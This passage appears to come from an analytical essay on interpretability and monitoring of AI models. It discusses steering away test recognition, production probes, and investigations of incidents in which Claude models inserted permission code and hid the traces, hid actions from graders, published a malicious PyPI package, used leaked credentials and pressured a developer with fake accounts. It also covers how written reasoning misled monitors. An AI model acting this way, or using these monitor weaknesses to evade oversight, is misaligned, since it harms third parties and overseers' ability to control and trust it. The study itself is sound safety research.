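Lindsey's team used a technique called steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. Nanda (2025) describes the method in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Let h_test be the activations on a prompt such as "you're in a test" and h_user those on a prompt such as "you are talking to a real user". The difference between them approximates a direction for recognising tests:

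v = h_test − h_user

During the alignment tests, the researchers subtracted this direction from the model's activations h:

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. With the change in place, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of tests. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction, although researchers had hoped that they would supply cleaner directions.

Anthropic could conclude that the 0% partly reflected the model's recognition of tests. People can check the new misbehaviour by reading the model's replies, without trusting the vector. But the 8% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves with real users. The rate could be higher for a model that didn't recognise tests at all, because the subtraction only partly removed that recognition. It could also be lower, because altering activations may have disturbed other parts of the model's processing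 and caused some of the misbehaviour.

The auditors of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, used the model's internals to study its motives. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes one case in which the model inserted code into a file to give itself permission for an edit it was not allowed to make. It then removed the traces and described the removal as innocent tidying. Features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active, and a tool that translates activations into text produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection" for the action.

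Anyone who reads the file's history can confirm that the code was inserted, so this evidence doesn't depend on the translation. The translation adds only the reason for the clean-up, which a careful reader might have guessed from the actions. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, discusses another episode, in which the model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from an automated grader but did not mention this in its written notes. That episode makes a stronger case for reading internals, because the notes alone would have given no warning. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model.

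Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview concluded that the model appeared to be the best-aligned the company had released, though it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. The audit of its successor, Claude Mythos 5, proved less informative. After that model broke into real systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release testing had not indicated misalignment that severe.

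Anthropic had never given a model a cybersecurity exercise that had mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and no permitted solution. White-box tools do not remove the problem of untested situations, because they read the activations that a particular input produces, and auditors have no activations to read from a situation they never try.

### Monitors on models in use

According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text. The compute that each kind of tool needs limits how widely a company can use it. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe on one layer adds 4,096 multiplications per token to the roughly 8 billion that the model already performs, an increase of one part in two million. A natural language autoencoder's 500-token description of a single token can take about 500 times as much compute as processing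 that token, because a copy of the model writes the description. A company can run a probe on everything, but would probably save the descriptions for samples and for cases flagged by a monitor that uses less compute.

The 2026 incidents are a rare test of monitors on misbehaviour that nobody had planted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real systems during hacking exercises. The company replayed three of the transcripts through monitors it had not been running on the exercises. The percentages are the share of the model's turns or actions that each monitor flagged.

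| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe classifiers for cyberattacks | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |
| Check on each proposed action in Claude Code, a coding product | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Later review of the transcript, including written reasoning | about 1% | about 50% | incident flagged |
| The same review without written reasoning | about 50% | – | incident probably missed |

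The probe classifiers would have stopped all three models, because a single flagged turn ends a session. But they flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet, because hacking was part of the exercises. For this reason, Anthropic does not use the classifiers in such exercises. They are good at recognising attacks but much less useful for detecting when an authorised attack becomes unauthorised.

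Written reasoning hindered the later review in one case and helped it in another. Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, which led the reviewing model to treat the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. The internal research model, however, wrote that it had caused harm. The reviewing model would probably have missed the incident without that statement, so a company cannot solve the problem just by ignoring what models write.

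The comparison in the table does not establish that probes, which normally read activations, work better than the other monitors, which read text. The check on proposed actions flagged more of Mythos 5's activity than the minimum given for the probes, and the later review improved as soon as Anthropic removed some of the text. The monitors were also looking for different things, so their percentages cannot be used to rank white-box and text-only methods. To measure the value of access to activations, a company would have to give the same task to two monitors that differ only in that access, and compare their false alarms as well as their detections.

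Since the incidents, Anthropic has also built classifiers to detect attempts to escape a test environment. They block the attempt, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic reports that they reliably catch this behaviour in the replayed transcripts. But it designed them after seeing the incidents, so this result is no better than success on a planted flaw at predicting whether they would catch unfamiliar misbehaviour. Anthropic uses a modified version of the classifiers during training. If training penalised everything that a monitor flagged, a model could learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour.

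### Reading internals after an incident

In the most serious of the four incidents, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computers. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database.

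Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was working in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took this at face value and said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. The investigators then looked for evidence that did not depend on the model's account.

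Most of that evidence came from running the model again on altered text:

- **Evidence out of context.** The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each computer response from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified only 1% as such.
- **Stronger signs of reality.** Just before the model committed to publishing the package, the investigators added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside its test environment about as often as before.
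- **An explicit statement.** When a line of output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.
- **Reminders.** A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, and 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

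These results support the conclusion that the model discounted evidence and tended to continue whatever it had started. They do not establish whether it "knew" that the internet was real, so the investigators examined its activations.

Researchers used natural language autoencoders and a second tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. When Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated, activations for words of doubt such as "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control text, so most of this signal also appears in the control text. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model had called it simulated. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often the descriptions present a simulated system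 as real.

The autoencoder's descriptions also showed repeated signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions (4%). One description read "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may only summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated.

The investigators asked the internal research model whether it would proceed if it knew its target was real. In 210 cases it said no but carried on, and 10 of those answers contained the signs of rationalisation. For comparison, the investigators found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison makes the count more informative only if there were enough such answers, and the same question produced just 15 in which the model said no and did not carry on. If the true rate were 10 in 210,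 a sample of 15 would contain no cases about 48% of the time.

Anthropic says the white-box results are inconclusive on their own and "weakly" suggest that the models' statements don't match their internal state. It trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most because researchers have more experience interpreting them, even though written reasoning had misled the company in July. The main reason to take the white-box results seriously is that several imperfect methods agree. Editing the text revealed more about causes than reading activations did, as in the tests by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues.

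Outsiders can check some of this work. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement giving METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to further transcripts and to employees for an investigation.

Another incident has already had two investigations. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The reason could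 be improved training, or that the models recognised the test.

Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises leave the same question open. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Steering like that used on Sonnet 4.5 could help separate the two explanations, but only to the extent that it removes the recognition of tests without changing anything else.

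### Why the network has to keep running

Rudin's complete explanation would replace the network, but a monitor depends on the network because it reads activations that exist only while the network is running. If a company replaced the network with readable rules, the monitor would have nothing to read, and the company would check the rules instead. Most of the methods in the incident investigations also depend on the network. Investigators have to run it to ask a follow-up question, try an edited transcript, or compute the activations behind an old decision.

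When METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the OpenAI incident, METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. They had to reconstruct the agents' reasons largely from what the agents had written, including transcripts that some of the agents had altered. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one.
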